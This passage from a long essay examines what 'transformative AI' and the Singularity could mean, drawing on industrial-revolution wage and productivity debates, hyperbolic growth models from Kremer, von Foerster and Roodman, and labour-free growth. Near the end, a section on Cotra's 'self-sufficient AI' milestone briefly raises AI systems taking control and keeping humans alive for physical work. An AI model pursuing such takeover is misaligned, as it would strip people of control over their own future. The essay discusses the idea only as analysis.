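This gave them three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one area, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also cause radical changes in the usual measures of human progress, such as health or income, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore belongs to their highest level, while their own use of the term covers much smaller changes, so a forecast made in one sense is little evidence about the other. They also gave no figure for how far health or income would have to move, so deciding whether a change reaches the top level still takes judgement.

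### Which part of the industrial revolution?

Faster growth is the most obvious basis for the comparison, but growth was slow during the industrial revolution itself. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity rose by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The later rate is about half a percent a year, which would be disappointing today. Much of the increase in output growth came from the shrinking importance of land in production. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, likewise found a gradual acceleration and no "take-off". The revolution was enormous because of the sustained growth that followed, so a definition based on its first sixty years requires much less than one based on its eventual results.

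A new source of energy is another candidate. Britain's use of coal and steam power is central to most accounts of the revolution, although *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) dates the start of the steam age as late as about 1830. None of the definitions of transformative AI above requires a new energy source.

People also left farming for other work, though in Britain many had done so early. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, puts agriculture's share of the British workforce at only 36 percent in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 percent in the poor countries on which economists later based their models of industrialisation. Someone who expects AI to resemble the industrial revolution in this respect is predicting new jobs, while the labour-free growth definition describes an economy that could grow without human workers.

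Finally, countries had to build new institutions. Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. On this view, a change could be as large as the industrial revolution and still fall short of the Singularity if societies learned to manage it. Bouscasse and colleagues find, though, that productivity growth began before the institutional reforms of seventeenth-century England, so those reforms can't have started it.

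### Engels' pause

Economists who worry about AI and jobs often have a different feature in mind, the decades when British workers seemed to gain little from industry. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. But between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

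Allen argues that wages lagged behind output because the new technology increased the demand for machinery and buildings. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, while the labour share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Factory owners invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages began to keep pace with output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation and the recovery without them.

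Both halves of the comparison are in dispute. The table shows the main estimates for 1780 to 1840.

| What rose | Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker | Crafts, using newer data | 38% |
| Real wages | Feinstein, the series that Allen quotes | 12% |
| Real wages | Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
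| Real wages | Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's wage series shows no lag, and Humphries and Weisdorf's shows hardly any. Most wage series are based on daily pay and a guess at how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that daily rates understate incomes during the industrial revolution. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these higher series.

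Crafts nonetheless disagrees with much of Allen's account. Using Allen's wage series but better output figures, he found that real wages rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose by about 16 percent. Wages then fell further behind, and by 1840 output per worker had risen 1.6 times as much since 1770 as real wages had. By 1850 the gap was small again.

His larger disagreement is over the labour share. This depends on wages relative to the price of what the country produces, whereas a worker's standard of living depends on the price of what the worker buys, such as bread. British output included cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, so a weekly wage could buy hardly any more bread than before even though the employer had to sell much more cloth to pay it. When Crafts measured wages against the prices of British output, the labour share rose from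 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits did take a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners.

The cause of the lag in wages also matters for any comparison with AI. Britain's population growth rose from about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent over the next fifty years. Under earlier economic conditions, according to Crafts, this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the stagnation to population growth. If they are right, the average British wage is poor evidence of how machines affect pay.

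Individual trades are better evidence. Handloom weavers gained at first, when machine spinning made their yarn cheaper, but lost both pay and decent working conditions once power looms took over (MIT Stone Center, 2026). The economist David Ricardo had thought machinery would always help workers, but changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) notes that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The Crafts figures are the best guide to the country as a whole, and they suggest a modest lag in living standards with no lasting fall in the labour share, which is compatible with ruin for the weavers.

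### Has the Singularity already happened?

If the industrial revolution is the standard of comparison, perhaps it was itself the Singularity. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". He wrote that the Singularity had happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. In physics, an event's past light-cone is the set of all earlier events that could have affected it.

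He went through the features people expect of the Singularity and found each of them in that period. Technology grew exponentially and in ways even geniuses failed to predict. Daily life, thought and social organisation changed so much that people lost their bearings. Railways and telegraphs are the obvious examples of what he called the annihilation of the constraints of space and time. He also identified markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems that process information, keep expanding and treat the people inside them "like straw dogs".

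Shalizi says that such a break has already occurred, so he doesn't refute the idea that one can. He accepts the analogy with the industrial revolution more fully than Karnofsky does, and objects to writers who place the event in the future. But he gives no reason why a second break could not happen. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that after two such transitions in 10,000 years, it is a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

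Whether Shalizi is right about 1918 depends on the definition. Growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating around then, so 1918 is a fair date for the end of the transition to a new growth rate. Under the growth-era definition, the industrial revolution was a singularity, though not the first and not necessarily the last. It was not one in Good's sense or Vinge's. Markets and bureaucracies may handle more information than any person, but Shalizi says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The industrial revolution also fails the labour-free growth definition, since factories, railways and government offices needed enormous numbers of workers.

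DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, took up Shalizi's claim with different dates. He wrote that the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns people are likely to keep living in. That would put much of the Singularity after Shalizi's closing date, which makes it harder to say how fast a "comparable" change would have to be.

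### The comparison in 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by telling the audience, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. The following week, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his prediction that AGI could arrive within four years. By August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) was explaining the singularity as the moment machines begin to speed up their own evolution, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

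Hassabis has said that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This could describe very different futures. By Allen's figure, output per worker rose 46 percent over 60 years. Ten times that gain in a tenth of the time is a rise of 460 percent in six years, or about 33 percent a year. If "ten times the impact" instead means ten industrial revolutions in a row, each multiplying output per worker by 1.46, output per worker rises 44-fold in those six years, or about 88 percent a year. If impact means health, knowledge or political power, the claim implies no growth rate.

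The speed is as uncertain as the size, because it depends on when the industrial revolution ended. A tenth of the period from the 1760s to the 1830s is about seven years, while a tenth of the period from 1760 to Shalizi's 1918 is nearly sixteen. In February, Hassabis had predicted a "renaissance" after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*), which fits the sixteen-year figure better.

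On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, used similar language in a statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the possible gains, and called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including, according to Axios, Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

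The statement is worded cautiously, with a "may" and two uses of "could", and Fortune (2026) took it as an admission that economists are "flying blind" on AI. The statement gives no measure of "larger" and does not say whether growth would stay high or whether the economy would still need workers, so people can sign it for different reasons. In the release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, stressed that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Daron Acemoglu, who had written about the cotton weavers, wanted to redirect AI so that it benefits workers.

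Agreement about the technology would not settle these differences. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a 2026 survey of economists in which the researchers separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how a given level of ability would affect the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the spread in long-run forecasts. Two economists could therefore expect the same AI capabilities by 2030 and still disagree about whether they would bring another industrial revolution or a somewhat better decade.

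## Does economic history point to another jump in growth?

Economic history only weakly supports the prediction of another jump in growth. The world economy grows much faster than it did before the industrial revolution, but the data for earlier times are too poor to show how growth sped up. Hanson divides the past into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Other researchers see a single hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy for thousands of years.

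If the hyperbolic reading is right, growth may well speed up again, but the rise of farming and the rise of industry were not jumps in growth. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes them as "gentle ripples" on a graph drawn to suit the curve. On this reading, the growth-era definition would lose the earlier cases it relies on.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The best-known explanation of hyperbolic growth comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food keeps more people alive. The simplest version of the model starts with a formula for output on a fixed amount of land:

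Y = A × P^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is the number of people. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before.

Kremer then assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until income per person is down to subsistence level. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones. If α is a half, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people. Finally, everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone else can copy it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Putting these assumptions together gives

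P′ = kP²

where P′ is the number of people added each year and k is a constant. The growth rate is kP, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Kremer's equation reaches infinity at a finite date because 1/P, each person's equal share of the planet, falls by the same amount every year. Suppose a billion people each have one unit of land, and the population is initially growing by 1 percent a year. Each person's share then falls by 0.01 units a year. After 50 years it is 0.5 units and there are 2 billion people. After 90 years it is 0.1 and there are 10 billion, and after 99 years it is 0.01 and there are 100 billion. After 100 years the share is zero, which would require infinitely many people. Under exponential growth, the share would fall by a constant percentage each year and never reach zero.

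David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an equation of the same form as Sandberg's for the growth of knowledge:

y′ = s × y^(1+B)

Here y can be population or output, s is a constant, and 1 + B replaces Sandberg's φ, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above 0. In Kremer's simple model, B is 1, and with a smaller B, growth accelerates more gradually. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found values of B slightly above 1.

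### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a curve of this kind to population in 1960. They used 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

P = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, and they called their article in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

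For decades the forecast looked surprisingly good. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date. It had taken the lead in the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 percent. Actual growth then slowed, while the formula's growth rate kept rising, to about 3 percent by 1994. For mid-2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses is 8.06 billion.

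The forecast failed because birth rates fell. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited by Roodman. In Kremer's loop, extra output leads to a larger population, but by the late twentieth century richer parents were generally having fewer children. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Kremer knew about the change and adjusted the model for it, as a commenter on Coefficient Giving's article points out.

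Two re-estimates from 2025 suggest that the doomsday formula fits only a few centuries of population growth. Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 BC to 3000 BC and somewhat faster growth after that. Around 1693, the number of people added each year began to rise about four times as steeply for a population of a given size, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find that the formula fits about 290 years of the industrial era, ending in the 1960s. Before that, they find long periods of exponential growth, with a rate that rose about 4.5-fold around 5500 BC, and more than 500 years of almost no growth around the time of the Roman Empire.

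Neither result fits the two readings neatly. The record has breaks, as Hanson claims, but population growth kept speeding up for most of the industrial era instead of settling at a steady rate. It is also uncertain when the breaks occurred. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, divides history into three hyperbolic episodes, and the last runs from 1400 to 1950 with no break for the industrial revolution. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues produced their 206 data points by smoothing scattered estimates from other sources, so the number exaggerates the amount of evidence.

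Yakovenko then predicts that population will peak at about 8.23 billion in 2030. The prediction comes from a curve chosen to turn the infinity into a peak, without a separate forecast of births and deaths. If population kept growing at about 1 percent a year, its rate around 2020, it would pass 8.23 billion by 2026.

### Roodman's model of world output

Falling birth rates ended hyperbolic population growth, but output could in principle have kept growing hyperbolically, because output per person was still rising. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore modelled gross world product. The main version of his model uses 36 estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, they rise from $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion. Roodman left out DeLong's fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods, which Hanson had used, because goods also improved before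 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

A shock to an economy also affects its later growth. A plague that delays an invention by a century, for example, delays everything that depends on that invention. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated any distance from it as error. Roodman instead added a random shock at every moment, along with a term for steady losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge. The model can then generate thousands of alternative histories. Starting from the same Stone Age economy, one simulated world reached infinite output before 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000.

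Roodman estimated B at 0.55, well above zero, the value for exponential growth. In his model, starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

There is also a theoretical reason to take the curve seriously. Standard growth models get steady growth by assuming that technology, and usually the workforce, grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Coefficient Giving's article gives an example without that assumption. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each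 input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If this continued for another generation, output would reach 1,764.

Roodman nevertheless had serious doubts about the result. When the model was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while the figures since 1990 were all low relative to predictions. A model of smooth acceleration with random noise should not miss in the same direction several times in a row. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, which favours the idea of separate eras.

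The model also performs badly on output per person. A typical simulated path starting in 10,000 BC reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Roodman had warned that the method suits total output better, because people do not invest "output per person" in producing more output per person.

The date of 2047 is less stable than the narrow range suggests. Changing the early figures within their margins of error moves it only to 2043 or 2050. But when Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later. With DeLong's output figures, also ending in 2000, the date was 2022.

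Roodman did not believe in infinite output either, since new inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He took the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of another surge.

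### How good are the figures?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel was more sceptical. He examined the sources behind the long-run estimates and found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The data were at least as consistent with a long period of no clear trend followed by a single transition around the industrial revolution.

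Comparing datasets does not help much, because they share sources. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas supplied most of Kremer's figures. The economic historian Angus Maddison also relied on it heavily for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

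Estimates of output are worse. What We Owe the Future found only two serious attempts to measure world output over the long run, by DeLong and by Maddison and his successors. DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, so his income figures add little independent evidence. The two series also disagree. Roodman notes that between AD 1 and AD 1000, output per person fell slightly in Maddison's figures but rose by more than a fifth in DeLong's.

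Hanson's hunting era also depends on two questionable estimates of very early populations. One puts half a million people on Earth around 750,000 BC, but Roodman checked the source and found that its own figures for land area and population density multiply to about 9.7 million. The scientist responsible agreed that there was probably a mistake. The corrected figure is more than twice the number of people alive at the end of the hunting era, so the population would have shrunk over that period instead of doubling every 250,000 years. The other estimate, for two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which people today descend, and the total population may have been larger.

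Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed in the discussion of Garfinkel's post how much the case for an early acceleration can depend on the population estimate for AD 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates, from about 4 million people to about 200 million, imply only a fiftyfold increase, so growth must have sped up long before industry. But suppose the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500. That rate gives a hundredfold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is close enough to fifty for steady growth to be plausible. One widely used database gives its estimate for AD 1 a margin of error of 75 percent.

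Garfinkel's regression shows the same uncertainty. Using population figures up to 1700, he found that B was probably between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth and values that would eventually lead to infinity. In the discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when the important question was whether it was above 0, and Garfinkel agreed.

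With so little data, the argument depends on which story was more plausible to begin with. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials, and because growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also gave population a one-time boost after 1500.

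Garfinkel thinks that hunting, farming and industrial societies were different enough to have grown in different ways. People who keep moving cannot accumulate much equipment, for example, and farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Industrial societies also had mass education, modern finance and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all of those things would have had to change at once. That might have happened if each change helped to cause the next. Garfinkel's example is Robert Allen's account of the industrial revolution, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines encouraged more research. Garfinkel concluded that the two readings were about equally plausible.

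### What each reading predicts

The two readings have different implications for the next few decades, and Garfinkel's idea of a single industrial transition adds a third possibility.

| Reading of the past | What growth should do next | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate eras | Stay near its present rate, then jump within a few years if a new era begins | There are only two past transitions |
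| One hyperbolic curve | Rise gradually, from about 9 percent a year in 2026 to nearly 20 percent in 2037 | Recent growth has been too slow |
| A single industrial transition | Follow no particular historical trend | It leaves out any earlier jump caused by farming |

The percentages for the hyperbolic curve come from Roodman's line towards 2047, on which the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. On that line, growth would have been more than 6 percent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7 percent a year. Random shocks could explain some of the shortfall, but each further decade of slow growth makes the hyperbolic reading less likely. Slow growth is much weaker evidence against the separate-eras reading, because that reading allows growth to remain steady until shortly before a jump.

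That makes the separate-eras reading hard to test, and two transitions are too few to give a reliable probability of a third. The estimate depends heavily on whether one counts in years or in doublings of the economy. Two jumps in 10,000 years imply about a 2 percent chance per century. But Hanson counts 26 doublings since the start of the hunting era, and two jumps in 26 doublings imply about an 8 percent chance per doubling. If the economy goes on doubling every 19 years, a century contains about five doublings, and the chance of a jump in that century rises to about one in three.

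Christiano prefers to count by doublings because a faster economy produces major changes more quickly. This is reasonable, but both calculations treat jumps as independent events with a constant probability. Industry could hardly have developed without farming, so the second jump was not independent of the first. Garfinkel thought that someone convinced by the separate-eras reading should consider at least one more jump more likely than not. His estimate has no deadline, so it is little help in judging the odds of a jump this century.

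### Could machines restore the loop?

People who still expect explosive growth reply that falling birth rates explain why it has not happened yet. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of the past 150 years. For most of the last 10,000 years, a richer economy could produce more of everything it needed, including workers. After birth rates fell, extra output could still go into more machines and ideas, but it no longer led to more people.

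In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains why growth has been steady. New ideas become harder to find as people use up the easier ones, so a constant rate of progress requires ever more people looking for them. In models of this kind, an exponentially growing population produces roughly exponential growth in output, which fits the record since 1880. If extra output could once again produce extra workers, the same models would predict accelerating growth.

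AI might close that gap. A response to Scott Alexander's essay *1960* notes that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer limit growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that an economy can build more computers per person, though not more human brains, and that those computers could do the work if AI were better than people at every valuable task. The paper predicts a strong acceleration in that case, but rules out infinite output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that automated research could set off a feedback loop of ideas and explosive growth.

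This is a better argument than extending a curve to 2047, because it explains why growth left the curve and what would have to change for it to return. It would hold even if every estimate of output before 1700 were wrong. But it depends on machines replacing people in research and production, and ancient population figures cannot show whether they will. History is also uncertain evidence for the loop itself. Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the importance of new ideas before modern times, when much growth came from clearing land and from the spread of crops and animals. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work the DeepMind paper cites, looked for signs of acceleration in modern economic data and concluded that growth of 20 percent a year was probably at least a century away.

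## What would it mean for growth not to need human labour?

Growth would not need human labour if output could keep rising after everyone had permanently stopped working. Writers often conflate this claim with claims about unemployment, wages or whether machines could outlast humanity.

Ajeya Cotra gave an example of this confusion on the 80,000 Hours podcast. On a panel about the future of AI, about seven of the ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have believed both. When Cotra questioned some of them, they said that AGI might mean something much milder. A better answer would have been that companies might keep hiring people even after machines could do the same jobs.

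### Five separate claims

The claims that most need separating are these:

- Most people have no job.
- Human labour earns almost none of total income.
- The economy could produce something without workers.
- Output could keep growing without workers.
- The machines could survive if every human died.

Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose 95 of every 100 adults lose their jobs, and the other five earn 60 percent of all income by directing the machines. The labour share would still be as high as in many countries today. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find a milder version in a model of an economy close to full automation, where total labour income can shrink because few jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

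Now suppose the five remaining workers only restart machines after a fault, which any of the 100 adults could do. Competition for the five jobs drives pay down until labour earns 1 percent of income. Yet if nobody turned up, the machines would stop one by one and output would fall to zero. In a competitive market, a wage reflects what one more worker would add, which can be tiny even when the economy would collapse without any workers.

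Next, suppose the machines can clear their own faults and build replacements. There are 1,000 of them, and each year they build 100 new ones while 150 wear out. Output continues after the workers leave, but it shrinks along with the stock of machines. If the machines could build 200 a year instead, the stock would grow by 5 percent, and growth could continue without workers.

Even that economy might depend on people who do no work. If the factories build only what customers order, and all the customers are human, production stops when there are no people left to place orders.

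The claims on this list need not come true in order. Those about jobs and income describe what actually happens, while the other three describe what would happen if people left. A country with full employment could therefore meet the labour-free growth definition. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, for example, people keep working after machines have taken over all the work that growth depends on.

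### Who makes which claim

In Forbes, Calum Chace (2025), who writes about AI, says he coined the term "economic singularity" a decade earlier for the moment when the vast majority of people can no longer get a job. He considers 2040 a reasonable guess for the date and expects a gap of a few years between this event and superintelligence.

Economists usually answer that automation makes production cheaper, which raises demand and creates new jobs. Chace accepts that this has been true for people so far, but it was not true for horses. About 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has two million today. He argues that nothing guarantees the new jobs will go to humans once machines can do mental as well as physical work. He also expects the change to be sudden. Workers can move into whatever paid work only people can do, so employment could stay high until machines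 can do the last of those jobs.

On this account, mass unemployment arrives at about the time machines can do all paid work, but the first could happen without the second. In a scenario from a discussion paper by Chace, companies dismiss most of their staff and keep a handful of people to set strategy. That could meet his definition of the economic singularity while production still depended on the people who stayed.

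The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner come closest to stating the labour-free growth definition explicitly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they describe the technological singularity as the stage at which the world economy, and civilisation with it, can carry on without "human input". This differs from labour-free growth because an economy can carry on without growing, and "human input" covers decisions as well as work. They consider faster growth, perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year, a likely result of the singularity rather than part of its definition. They cite Kurzweil and Roodman for the idea, although Kurzweil's Singularity is based on the pace of change and Roodman's on a formula that reaches infinity.

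*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an industrial base that "grows itself" and can keep doubling "without being bottlenecked by human labour", though it doesn't call this a Singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this if AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled workers. Growth that isn't bottlenecked by human labour may still need some people, however. *Industry 4.0?* (Growiec, 2023) shows that growth can continue with a constant population, even if some essential mental work always needs people, so long as discoveries make further discoveries easier. In theory, therefore, the economy could keep growing without adding workers well before it could do without human labour altogether.

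Workers also save part of their pay, and their savings help to buy machines. Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without this money. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI cover all the investment that further automation requires.

Suppose total income is 100 and continued automation costs 20 a year. Workers receive 40 and save 10 percent of it, or 4. The owners of machines and AI receive 60 and save 30 percent, or 18. Together they save 22, which is enough, but the owners' savings alone would be 2 short. If the owners' income rises to 70, they save 21 and can fund automation without the workers' savings. This would hold even if total income had fallen to 98, so automation can become easier for owners to fund even as it lowers output. An economy past breakaway may still need workers in its factories, because the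 condition requires only that the owners' savings can pay for continued automation.

### If every human died

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed AI's ability to survive without humans as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term she thinks people have watered down. A self-sufficient AI population would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

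Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes what growth without human labour would require. Robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. At first, the AI systems might run more copies of themselves by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, the systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. All this would require new science.

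It would also require people to have handed over the machinery beforehand. An AI system might know how to run a power grid, but if humans still did the repairs, it could lose power soon after they died. Coinlive reports that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI. Under his definition, if all humans disappeared and the AI had been loaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation by itself. His test assumes the robots exist, whereas Cotra's depends on whether anyone has built enough of them.

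Self-sufficient AI could do without much of the present economy, including restaurants, hospitals and most farms. Suppose the world's output is 100, and the industries that AI needs to reproduce itself account for 2 of that. If humans died and everything else stopped, output would fall by 98 percent. If the remaining industries then doubled in size every year, output would pass its old level within six years. Growth would have continued without human labour, but only after this collapse. The labour-free growth definition leaves open whether such a collapse is allowed, and a forecaster who rules it out is predicting a much later event.

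Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She adds that they might take control much earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work.

### Removing people from one sector at a time

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applied the same thought experiment to individual sectors. Imagine that nobody can do any of the work people now do in farming, for example, and ask how far output would fall. She distinguishes three thresholds:

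- **Adequacy**: machines alone could produce something, however little.
- **Parity**: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy**: output would rise if the people left.

Parity can't come before adequacy. As long as losing the people would cost all of the output, losing the machines can't cost more.

| Sector | If the people left | If the machines left | Threshold reached |
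|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Output falls to zero | Output falls by well over 90% | None |
| Chess, in games won per dollar | Results improve | Results collapse | Supremacy |
| AI research | Progress stops within weeks, in Cotra's judgement | Progress slows | Probably none |
| Chip production | Output falls to zero | Output falls to zero | None |

The two losses in farming add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. Tractors make a farmer many times more productive, but they go unused without a farmer. In chess, by contrast, a person working with a computer can draw against another computer only by accepting every move their own computer suggests.

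AI research is the hardest case to judge. Cotra thought that teams of AI agents would get stuck if all the human researchers left, but said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. No company would test this by handing over its research at that point, because progress would be so slow. The share of research that AI already does can't show whether it has reached adequacy either, since that work may depend on the part people still do.

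She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within one more year. If "a couple" means two, supremacy would come around 2031. She thinks AI would by then need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including those for mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing. Reaching the same three thresholds in AI production, which includes everything from power stations to the machines that make chips, would then mostly require building enough robots.

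An economy can automate one sector and still need people in all the others. AI research, for example, could pass every threshold while relying on electricity from power stations that people run. Adequacy in research alone is therefore far short of an economy that grows without human labour. Adequacy in AI production is much closer to self-sufficient AI, because AI production would depend on few other sectors.

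These thresholds also show why labour-free growth and mass unemployment could be years apart. At adequacy, a firm that dismissed all its workers would lose nearly all its output. Only at supremacy would a firm produce less by keeping human workers, even unpaid ones.

### Cotra and Lee on how long it will take

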